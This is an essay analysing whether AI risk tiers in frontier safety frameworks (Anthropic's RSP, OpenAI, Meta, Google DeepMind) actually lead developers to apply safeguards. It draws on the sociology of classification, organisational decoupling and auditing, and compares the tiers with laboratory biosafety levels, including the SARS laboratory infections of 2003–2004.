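# Do risk tiers for AI models replace the work of reducing their risks?

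## What a risk tier is and what it would mean for one to replace safeguards

A risk tier is a named level, such as "High" or "ASL-3", that an AI company or a regulator assigns to an AI model to indicate how dangerous the model is or how strictly its developer has to handle it. Most leading developers set out their tiers in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks concentrate on a few severe dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that act or carry out AI research with little human involvement. European Union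 law also sorts AI systems into classes.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, defines tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards apply at each level. Models are made safer by the safeguards, not by the assignment of a tier. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, limits on access, a delay before release, and security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run with the protections removed). The memo calls sorting models into tiers "only a first step". It would be a problem if developers stopped there, with a tier assigned but no safeguards applied.

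### From test to safeguard

Under a typical scheme, the developer tests the model, compares the results with a threshold, assigns a tier, and applies the safeguards attached to that tier.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is hard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind these frameworks, describes an ideal experiment for weapons in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a biological weapon, and see whether they did better than a group without the model. Because nobody can run that experiment, evaluators use stand-ins, such as laboratory exercises with a harmless organism or, far more often, chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these easier tests is probably far from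 being useful to a terrorist, but one that passes may or may not be useful. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, reported that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either.

Developers could set the threshold by the computing power used in training, the estimated probability of harm, or the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports that most frameworks use capabilities. Capabilities are easier to measure than probabilities and track danger more closely than computing power does, but they are still a proxy for risk. US aviation limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion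 per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that limit with AI capability thresholds, which mark what a model could make possible and often leave out who is likely to try it.

Vaguely worded thresholds are also a problem. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that loose definitions cannot work as triggers. For example, two reasonable observers might disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

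The company then assigns the tier, mostly on its own authority. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no established way to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

Applying the safeguards is the expensive part. Some safeguards protect the weights from theft. Others hinder misuse of the released model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by screening its inputs and outputs. Caputo and colleagues note that such measures often cost a lot and restrict what customers can do. They also want developers to repeat the whole sequence, from before training until well after release. A new jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to break its rules) can make an old model more dangerous than it was when the company assigned it to a tier.

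### If-then commitments

A developer links a risk tier to a safeguard by making a promise in advance, which Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model turns out to have capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place.

In his example, the "if" is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and something like a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should neither release nor store the model.

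Companies had practical reasons to like the idea. Defences against severe misuse can take a long time to build, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief argues that setting thresholds before development leaves time for that work. Without thresholds, decisions about safeguards become ad hoc. Thresholds also direct effort to where the danger is greatest. The developer of a harmless model has to do little beyond testing it, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes its own framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Karnofsky also saw a political advantage. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can support the same promise, because the sceptics think it will require little more than running tests.

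He acknowledged that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also suggested escape clauses for a developer whose less careful rivals were about to overtake it.

### Inherent and residual risk

Ziosi and colleagues take from older safety industries the distinction between inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are working.

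An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that two models, left unprotected, would each have a 1% chance per year of enabling a severe attack. Model A has safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, and Model B has safeguards that stop 50%. If risk falls in line with the share of attempts stopped, then

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − share of attempts stopped)

which gives 0.1% a year for Model A and 0.5% for Model B. Model B is five times as dangerous to the public. Yet both models carry the same tier, because the tier reflects what they could do without protection. If Model A's developer switched off every safeguard tomorrow, its residual risk would rise tenfold and its tier would stay where it was.

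Real safeguards are harder to score than this. Suppose an attacker can try five times, and each try has an independent chance of getting through. At least one try then gets past Model A's safeguards about 41% of the time, and past Model B's about 97% of the time. The residual risks become roughly 0.41% and 0.97%, so Model B's safeguards barely reduce its risk. To work out its residual risk, a developer needs to know how attackers behave as well as how often a filter works.

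Many frameworks provide for a second check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a first threshold for capabilities that could enable extreme harm, and a second for whether the model, with its safeguards on, is acceptable to release or train further. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists inherent risk assessment, mitigation, residual risk assessment and a decision on acceptance as separate steps. But *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no framework that stated the level of residual risk its company would accept.

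A company could instead base the tier on residual risk. OpenAI's first framework partly did this, allowing release only for models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Such a scheme could distinguish Model A from Model B, but a company could then lower a model's tier by making optimistic assumptions about its own filters.

### Scales of danger and scales of protection

Some tiers grade how dangerous a model is and others grade how well its developer protects it, but their names don't make clear which. Bengio and colleagues compiled the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its version. Five of the compiled frameworks divide as follows.

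| Company | Tiers | What the scale grades | What follows from the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Danger | High calls for safeguards and security controls; Critical halts development until these meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical | Danger | Moderate allows release with safeguards; High rules out release; Critical stops development |
| NVIDIA | MR1 to MR5 | Danger | Documentation at the bottom; at the top, a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee |
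| Anthropic | ASL-1 to ASL-3, higher levels undefined | Protection | From ASL-2 up, models must meet that level's standards for deployment, security or both |
| G42 | Level 1 to Level 4 | Protection | Basic safeguards at the bottom, maximum security at the top |

Anthropic describes each AI Safety Level as a set of required safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues explain ASL-3 as "substantially increased catastrophic misuse risk". A reader told that a model is "ASL-3" could reasonably conclude either that it is unusually dangerous or that it is unusually well guarded.

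A danger label can be accurate even on a model with no protection at all, while a protection label on that model would be false, and an outsider with enough access could show that it was. A protection label can also be true but misleading if the safeguards it stands for are too weak for what the model can do.

### Substitution

Substitution occurs when assigning a tier takes the place of the safeguards that should follow. The tier may well be correct, but people treat the matter as settled because the model has one. This differs from a sorting error, where weak tests miss a capability and the model is put in too low a tier. Substitution comes in degrees. A company might do nothing further, only write a document, or install a safeguard months late.

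The people who designed these schemes instead expected tiers to force companies to build safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the mechanism as something close to embarrassment. A company that has told the public what safe development requires will work hard not to fall short, even if the promise is not ironclad. A declared goal also helps inside the company, because a filter requires cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 to work on its policy, and he believes that its defences against jailbreaks on weapons questions, part of the ASL-3 safeguards, would be weaker without the policy. Anthropic has reached the same conclusion. These are insiders' judgements about what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe. Still, they concern a specific safeguard, and Karnofsky led the effort to replace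 the old scheme, so he was hardly defending it.

Sceptics expect tiers mainly to give the appearance of control. Sociologists have long studied organisations that adopt a visible label without doing the work behind it, and AI companies have motives to do the same. Ziosi and colleagues warn that firms may game thresholds or definitions to escape regulation. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk. Karnofsky's experience is also evidence for this view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare Anthropic's models below the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have committed the company to a pause or slowdown, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Some commenters on his post on the online forum LessWrong are harsher. One argues that a promise the company can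 change at any time was never a commitment, and another objects that people had chosen careers based on it.

Both expectations could be right about different tiers, so each case needs its own answer to four questions.

1. Did the tier name a specific safeguard in advance? Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards but left the company to match them to capability levels case by case, as Karnofsky pointed out at the time. NVIDIA's upper tiers call for assessment and sign-off, which may lead to safeguards but do not lower the risk themselves.

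2. Was the safeguard in place when the tier required it? The date that counts is the day the safeguard began working, which may fall well after the day the company announced it.

3. Is there evidence that it lowered the risk? Results from people who tried to break the safeguard are worth more than a description of it. Crediting the tier takes further evidence, because companies also protect models for other reasons. Google DeepMind, for one, says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches any threshold.

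4. What happened to anyone who skipped it? Karnofsky's mechanism depends on embarrassment, and embarrassment depends on somebody finding out. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, with little public information and no standardised external audits.

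## How sociologists explain labels that stand in for action

In the nineteenth century, ships that had stopped at ports on the way back from Mecca had to wait in quarantine long enough for anyone carrying an infection to fall ill. Travellers then received a clean bill of health and could move freely. The wait was expensive for the ships, and a black market in clean bills soon appeared. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how people build and use classifications, mentions this only in passing, but it is a clear case of a label replacing the action it stood for. A clean bill was valuable because it was meant to show that its holder had completed quarantine, so people would pay for one to avoid the quarantine.

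Sociologists have mostly studied organisations where the label ends up standing in for the work even though nobody commits fraud. They have several explanations, and each requires different evidence.

### Categories that hide the choices behind them

Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes that people sort things into so they can do some kind of work. A main example is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death and illness. The original list had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Bowker and Star argue that a system like this becomes infrastructure once people have built it into forms and software. It then works best when nobody notices it, and people forget that somebody chose where to draw the lines.

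When people forget those choices, the resulting figures look firmer than they are. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations on a single death certificate. Most doctors find the certificate boring and clinically unimportant, so they fall back on favourite categories, which differ by region. Autopsies are rare, and their findings often disagree with the code on the certificate. A statistician who receives the national totals sees none of this. Bowker and Star call the result "the substitution of precision for validity", a phrase they borrow from Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, two critics of psychiatric diagnosis.

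An AI risk tier also depends on choices, such as which tests to run and how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful". A customer or minister who hears only that a model is "High" doesn't learn what those choices were. This makes a badly chosen safeguard harder to spot, though it doesn't remove any safeguards.

Categories can also change the things people put in them. Once officials have posted a house as condemned, people feel free to trash it. The consequences of a category also change how people apply it. In early nineteenth-century England, a huge number of crimes carried the death penalty, even stealing a loaf of bread. Few juries would impose the maximum sentence, and the number of executions fell even as the penal code grew harsher. The pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic had a similar cause. If a label has serious enough consequences, the people who assign it will look for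 reasons not to. This leads to misclassification rather than to labels replacing action, but the two problems are connected, because a company or regulator that attaches heavier duties to a tier to keep it from being an empty label also gives people more reason to avoid assigning it.

### Unlike things on one scale

*What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019), a review of research on quantification, defines commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric. The definition comes from a 1998 article by Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens. Prices and university rankings are everyday examples.

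The US Bureau of Reclamation had planned for decades to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai people lived. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, Espeland (1994) drew on a year's work as a social analyst in the bureau's investigation. The planners rated and weighted the social effects of each option and combined them into one number, in what they called a Social Well Being Account. They included the forced removal of the Yavapai in the same total as the reduction in floods and the relocation of a small number of non-Indian residents.

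This method counted only each plan's future effects, so it had no proper place for the past. In the winter of 1875 the government had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles to an Apache reservation, and many died on the way. To the Yavapai, that history was a large part of what another removal would mean. They denied that anything could outweigh their land. "You don't sell your mother," one teenager said. The planners did give the loss of the land a large weight, and they cited the history to justify it, but enough of something else could still outweigh it.

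Hauser (2016), in *Comparable metrics*, an essay on social statistics, treats the loss of information as unavoidable if measures are to let researchers compare populations and accumulate evidence. The loss is a fault only when a decision depends on the missing information.

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A risk below the cut on both scales rates Low, one above it on a single scale rates Medium, and one above it on both rates High. A risk's expected loss is its likelihood multiplied by its severity.

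| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.48 | Low | 0.23 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.06 |

A manager who works down from the highest rating will deal with B first, although A is almost four times as bad.

Such reversals are common. A Low risk can have an expected loss of nearly 0.25, while a Medium risk can have one close to zero. If risks fell evenly across the Medium cells, about 69% of them would have a smaller expected loss than the worst Low risks. (The exact share is the natural logarithm of 2.)

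In Cox's most damaging example, severe harms are unlikely and mild harms are likely, as is often the case in practice. Likelihood and loss always add up to 0.75, and the expected loss is their product. For a Low risk, both numbers lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so the expected loss is between 0.125 and 0.141. For a Medium risk, one number is above 0.5 and the other is below 0.25, so the expected loss is less than 0.125. Every Low risk is therefore worse than every Medium one, and a manager would do better to choose between them at random than to follow the ratings.

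Most AI companies set their tiers by capability, so this arithmetic does not apply directly, but dividing a continuous scale into tiers causes the same problem. Two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and get different safeguards, while two models that differ greatly in danger can both fall above it and get the same ones.

### Rules that organisations adopt for appearance

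Organisations often keep elaborate formal structures that have little to do with how their members work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that an organisation adopts a department or a procedure because society expects a proper organisation to have one. According to the abstract, conforming brings legitimacy and resources and improves the organisation's chances of survival, whether or not the work gets any better.

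Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, with illustrations from schools, hospitals and firms. A company must have a doctor treat a sick worker by accepted medical procedures, but whether the treatment works matters less. Hospitals can count the patients they treat and pay little attention to how many they cure. Close inspection would expose the gap between formal structure and daily work, so managers avoid it, and people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

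This can happen without anyone lying. Society's expectations are general and sometimes contradict each other, and an organisation that followed all of them to the letter might get very little done. Adopting a rule formally without changing how it works can be a sensible way for an organisation to cope.

As more organisations adopt a structure, it looks more obligatory to the rest, and the organisations come to resemble one another. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews the research on this process. Twelve AI companies now have broadly similar safety frameworks, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. The same thing would happen if the first company had found a good idea, so the resemblance is weak evidence for either explanation.

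Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) divides decoupling into two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, a rule exists on paper but nobody carries it out. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the rule but it does not achieve its purpose. They think the second kind is spreading, because funders, regulators and the public increasingly check whether organisations follow their own policies. An organisation under that pressure hires the staff and runs the procedure, often at considerable cost, without anyone knowing whether the procedure helps.

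In the first kind, an AI company would promise a misuse filter for models in a certain tier, then release such a model without one. An inspector with a checklist would catch this. In the second, the company would pass the same inspection because it installed the filter on time and described it accurately, even though attackers could get round it within hours.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) helps to explain why inspectors so often work from checklists. Power, an accounting scholar, studied the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. Financial auditors cannot recheck every transaction in a large company, so they examine the company's own controls and test samples. As auditing spread, inspectors in other fields also came to examine how organisations checked themselves. Organisations responded by producing records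 that inspectors could read. Teaching and medical care, which are harder to inspect than records, could go largely unexamined.

An auditor could likewise confirm that an AI company ran its tests, wrote its report and had the right committee sign it. These checks cover the company's procedures around the model. Someone has to try getting weapons advice from the model to find out whether a determined user could.

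### How labels create duties, and how empty rules come to bind

Timmermans and Epstein point out in *World of Standards* that people tend to praise standards and complain about standardisation, although neither can last long without the other. Safeguards and tiers depend on each other in much the same way. A company that promises to protect "dangerous models" has promised very little until it states which models those are. Once it has named a class and attached a safeguard to it, an employee, a journalist or a judge can point to a particular model and ask where the safeguard is.

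Organisations without categories do not necessarily pay closer attention to each case. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, draw on interviews with managers and software developers in the biopharmaceutical industry. Companies there had no procedure for deciding which systems their AI ethics principles covered, and they struggled even to list their AI systems. Sorting also saves effort. If a company has time to test only four of its twenty models thoroughly, a tier that picks out most of the dangerous ones is very useful, even with some of the mistakes that Cox describes.

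A label can also draw attention to work that an organisation has been ignoring. Bowker and Star studied nursing researchers in Iowa who classified what nurses do, at first in 336 entries. Much of this work had never appeared in medical records. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room," one nurse said. With a name for each task, nurses could compare work across hospitals, study its results and argue for resources. The list also made it easier for managers to monitor them, as its designers knew. Karnofsky makes much the same case for declared safety goals inside an AI company.

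Espeland's account of the Arizona dam counts against the hardest part of the case against labels, which concerns rules that an organisation adopts for show. In its first thirty years of planning, the bureau produced numerous reports that never mentioned the Yavapai. In 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to publish a statement of environmental effects before any major project but did not require them to choose the least harmful option. At first the bureau complied only ceremonially, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. It treated the law as a minor obstacle, and its 1972 statement on the wider water project left the Yavapai out again. The bureau did cover them in a 1976 statement on the dam, where it reasoned that they would probably survive this forced relocation because they had survived earlier ones.

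That statement was public and helped rally the Yavapai and their supporters against the dam. The bureau later withdrew it. Environmental groups had meanwhile learned to use such statements as a weapon, and the courts forced agencies to hire people who could prepare them. "How were we supposed to know that this law would matter?" a senior manager asked Espeland. The bureau, which engineers had dominated since 1902, now employed sociologists, biologists and planners, and in 1978 it began the largest study in its history.

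*The Struggle for Water*, Espeland's later book on the case, recounts that the bureau never got its dam. The 1994 article does not try to explain that outcome, so it cannot show that the law stopped the dam. It does show that a paperwork rule the agency had not taken seriously changed who worked there and whose losses it had to consider. The rule became binding, but the new staff who applied it still lost important information when they introduced the single-number scoring that many Yavapai felt misrepresented them.

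Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes another case, at an urban American elementary school. Accountability had been official policy there for some time, but teachers had run their classrooms much as they liked. When a new principal began to enforce the policy, classroom practice moved closer to it, but the enforcement caused turmoil among the teachers.

In both cases, the rule began to constrain people when someone had the power and a reason to insist on it. Courts, outside groups and newly hired specialists did so at the bureau, and the principal did so at the school. A voluntary AI framework can lead a company to appoint specialists, but outsiders can't enforce it in court unless a law makes the company answerable for what it has published.

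### Risk classes for AI

Mökander and colleagues sort existing schemes for classifying AI into three models. The Switch only separates AI systems from other systems. The Ladder, which includes company risk tiers, ranks systems by the risk they pose. The Matrix classifies systems by several features together, such as the context of use and the input data, and is not a risk matrix of Cox's kind. They argue that a good scheme should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. Stability is hard for AI tiers to achieve, since both models and jailbreaks keep changing.

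They accept that good classification "may facilitate but never guarantee morally good outcomes", and they deliberately leave aside whether organisations that adopt ethical principles intend to follow them. That limit is reasonable for a paper about classification, but it excludes the problem Meyer and Rowan were writing about.

The European Union's AI Act raises the problem of commensuration again, because its risk classes cover threats to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Engineers can estimate how often a machine will injure somebody, but nobody can estimate in the same way how much a hiring program will damage the right to equal treatment, because courts decide case by case whether an interference with a right is acceptable, weighing it against its purpose. Lawmakers make a political judgement when they put such a program in a high-risk class, and though the judgement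 may be a good one, the word "risk" makes it look like a measurement.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger also bears on company tiers. In his terms, people face a risk when they attribute a possible harm to their own decision, and a danger when they attribute it to somebody else's. A developer that decides a model's residual risk is acceptable is taking a risk. For everyone outside the company, who had no part in that decision, the same model is a danger. Better testing may make the harm less likely, but it does not give outsiders a say in the decision.

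### Signs that each mechanism is at work

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what an observer would find at an AI company.

| Mechanism | Signs that it is at work | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden choices | People rely on the tier without knowing which tests and judgements produced it; old cut-offs stay in use after the reasons for them have gone | The company publishes its reasoning and moves the line when better tests appear |
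| Lost information | Models with very different dangers get identical safeguards; money goes to the higher tier when the lower one holds more risk | Decision-makers look at the underlying results and depart from the tier when the results call for it |
| Policy–practice decoupling | The company releases a model without the safeguard its tier requires, and nobody has to answer for it | Dated records show the safeguard working when the tier required it; the company delays a release because it is not ready |
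| Means–ends decoupling | The safeguard runs as described, and attackers succeed about as often as they did without it | Skilled outsiders have much more trouble causing harm with the safeguard on |
| Checking the paperwork | Auditors see only documents and procedures | Auditors attack the safeguard themselves, and the company fixes what they find |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A safeguard may be late because the company never took the promise seriously, or because the engineering was harder than it expected. The company's actions in the meantime help show which. If it held the model back or limited access to it, the tier was affecting its decisions. If it released the model on schedule and promised the safeguard for later, decoupling is the better explanation. Actions that sacrifice revenue are generally better evidence than statements, because an organisation that only wants to appear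 safe has little reason to take them.

An observer who visited the Bureau of Reclamation in 1972 would have concluded that the rule existed only on paper, but by 1978 it was reshaping the agency. AI safety frameworks are only a few years old, so a tier that changes nothing today could still come to constrain what a company does. The Arizona case suggests that the people who would make that happen are staff whose jobs depend on the rule and outsiders who can see when the company breaks it and do something about it.

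## Laboratory biosafety levels, the model for Anthropic's scale

Biologists use two scales for work with dangerous microbes, and both run from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify organisms by how much harm they can do, while biosafety levels classify laboratories by the equipment and practices that keep organisms from infecting staff or escaping. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels.

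*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) traces the risk groups to a 1969 proposal. Organisms in group 1 do not make healthy adults ill. Those in group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Group 3 organisms cause serious or fatal disease but pose a low risk to the wider community, and a treatment or vaccine may exist. Group 4 organisms threaten the community as well, and usually have no treatment or vaccine.

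A risk group is therefore roughly a rating of inherent risk, while a biosafety level is a rating of safeguards. Level 1 allows work on an open laboratory bench. The table lists the main controls at the other levels. It draws on Labster's teaching resource *Summary of biosafety level* and Garbuglia and colleagues' account of level 3 buildings.

| Level | Main controls | Organisms often handled there |
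|---|---|---|
| 2 | A biosafety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure for the work that filters its air); lab coat, gloves and, where needed, face protection | Measles virus, hepatitis B virus |
| 3 | A cabinet, respiratory protection and overshoes; a separate area behind double doors; air pressure low enough that air flows inward; fine filters in the ventilation | The bacteria that cause tuberculosis and anthrax |
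| 4 | A fully sealed cabinet, or another cabinet whose user wears a full-body suit with its own air supply | Ebola virus |

A biosafety level consists of controls, so a laboratory cannot properly hold the level without them. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* reports that 33 laboratory rooms in Thailand applied for a level 2 certificate, and 16 met the criteria and received one in March 2019. Some of the others needed only small corrections, but many needed major changes to their buildings and working practices. The rooms had to have the safeguards before they could be certified, whereas under most AI frameworks the tier comes first and the company then has to supply the safeguards.

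Laboratories with a high biosafety level can still have safety gaps. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* assessed 25 level 3 and seven level 4 laboratories in Europe against a checklist in 2016 and 2017. Eight of the level 3 laboratories did not hold yearly emergency exercises. Nineteen level 3 laboratories and six level 4 laboratories had not validated their treatment of liquid waste. The checklist may be stricter than some countries' requirements, so these laboratories may still have qualified for their level. But viruses can escape through liquid waste. Garbuglia and colleagues report that investigators linked a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site.

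### The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the following months, people caught the virus at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

The Singapore case involved a doctoral student who had worked with West Nile virus on 23 August in a level 3 laboratory at the Environmental Health Institute. He became ill three and a half days later. Tests found that the frozen sample he had used also contained SARS virus, according to CIDRAP's *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says*. An 11-member panel of local and foreign experts blamed inappropriate procedures and cross-contamination, according to *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003), from Singapore's Ministry of Health. *SARS nearly escapes from lab via researcher* reports that the panel also found wide differences in safety procedures among staff. Garbuglia and colleagues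 add poor training, poor records and faulty equipment, including problems with the air filters. The panel found no sign that the student had infected anyone else.

One person caught SARS at a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) attributes that escape to poor oversight.

The 2004 Beijing outbreak began differently. World Health Organization (WHO) investigators found that all the infected laboratory workers had used the same general laboratory, Infection Control Today reported. As far as anyone knew, nobody had done research with live SARS virus there, but staff had used virus that a level 3 laboratory in the same institute had treated to inactivate it. The dates fitted the workers' likely incubation periods. WHO asked for further work to check that the treatment worked and did not rule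 out other explanations. Garbuglia and colleagues count four cases in China and place them in a level 3 laboratory, but the WHO investigation is better evidence of where the infected staff worked.

If the treated virus was the source, the Beijing case comes close to substitution in the strict sense. Once staff regarded the virus as inactivated, they handled it without level 3 controls, relying on the label "inactivated" instead of the cabinet and air filters. Something similar happened a decade later at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly. Singapore is a more ordinary case of policy–practice decoupling. The laboratory had a suitable biosafety level for SARS virus, but its staff did not work to that standard.

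Nobody knows how many infections biosafety controls have prevented, so a handful of infections cannot show that biosafety levels fail to reduce risk. Decroly and colleagues call accidents "vanishingly rare" in well-managed level 4 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, of which 69% involved procedural errors by staff. That count is probably too low, since many laboratories are not required to report accidents and face no penalty for failing to report them.

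The SARS virus belonged to risk group 3, but during the epidemic laboratories tested patients' samples for it at level 2, with gloves, masks and eye protection, according to *Laboratory Containment of SARS Virus* (Lim, 2006). Lim found it notable that nobody caught SARS in a laboratory during that period, even though many laboratories handled infectious material. Research laboratories grow viruses in quantity, which is more dangerous than testing a patient's sample, so this doesn't mean that level 2 is safer than level 3. But it does suggest that the danger depends heavily on what people do with an organism.

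### How the organism's number came to decide the laboratory

Users of the two scales often overlooked this. *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* (Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, 2018) described a widespread assumption that a group 2 organism required a level 2 laboratory, a group 3 organism a level 3 laboratory, and so on. The matching numbers encouraged this assumption. Because they assumed this, laboratories did not routinely assess the risk of their own procedures.

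Choosing protections by organism alone gave some lab work too much protection and other work too little, according to Cena-Diez (2026) in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*. Tuberculosis bacteria in a sealed culture expose staff to very little, but breaking up a concentrated sample with sound waves is much more dangerous because it can throw droplets into the air. A rule based only on the organism requires the same protection for both jobs. It can also require different protection for the same job in different countries. Bickell points out in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that the anthrax bacterium belongs to risk group 2 in some countries and group 3 in others.

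Kojima and colleagues were mainly worried about too much containment. Laboratories typically handled Ebola virus only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure, and this may have led countries to build more of these facilities than they needed. They are expensive to run, and in poorer countries they can take money from everyday laboratories, which then become more vulnerable to accidents. The emphasis on engineering also drew attention away from training. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the best-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker", and a review of recent infections had traced most of them to human factors such as misused protective equipment and missing procedures.

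The biosafety level number replaced the work of finding out which safeguards a particular job required. Laboratories still had safeguards, often more than they needed, so this failure differs from the one that worries critics of AI risk tiers.

### WHO's change of 2020

Kojima coordinated the next edition of WHO's manual, which laboratories around the world treat as a standard. *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) calls the automatic link between risk group and biosafety level a "misconception" and attributes it partly to how earlier editions described the two scales. It replaces the four levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to all work and are enough for most of it. Heightened control measures, such as a biosafety cabinet or respiratory protection, deal with specific extra risks. Maximum containment measures are for the rare work that could have catastrophic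 consequences.

To choose among them, a laboratory first estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how severe the consequences would be, given the organism, the procedure, the equipment and the skill of the staff. This is the inherent risk, which WHO calls the initial risk. The laboratory then decides how much risk is acceptable, selects controls and estimates the residual risk. If that is still too high, it adds more controls or doesn't do the work.

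WHO illustrates the method with an organism that spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment.

| Procedure | Initial risk | Measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Preparing a sputum sample and examining it under a microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing the organism on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Core requirements plus, for example, respiratory protection | Low |
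| Growing more than 10 litres to expose animals through the air | High | Core requirements plus, for example, a cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |

Under the old habit, all four jobs could have been done in the same kind of laboratory. WHO (2021) later gave COVID-19 as a real example, since people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while growing the virus required heightened controls.

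The method rates initial risk with a matrix of likelihood and consequence, and Cox showed that such matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. WHO tells laboratories to acknowledge such limits and keep using professional judgement. A laboratory short of money might also be tempted to call a higher risk acceptable, but WHO explicitly forbids this and says that a laboratory that cannot pay for the controls should not do the work.

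### What a fixed level offered

Recent reservations about the new approach are mostly about how to apply it. Cena-Diez supports the change but notes that the guidelines leave each institution to work out the details, and that many decisions still start from the organism. WHO expects the results to "vary considerably from laboratory to laboratory". Two laboratories doing the same work could reach different answers, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory chose its answer for good local reasons or for convenience. A fixed level is cruder, but an inspector can check it by looking for required equipment, such as a biosafety cabinet.

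Cena-Diez's remedy is an eight-step procedure that combines the risk group with the exposure a task creates and still ends in a biosafety level. An online tool lets several people assess the same task separately and measures how far they agree. Cena-Diez has checked the procedure against six worked examples but has not yet tested agreement across institutions, so it is unknown whether the procedure makes judgements more consistent.

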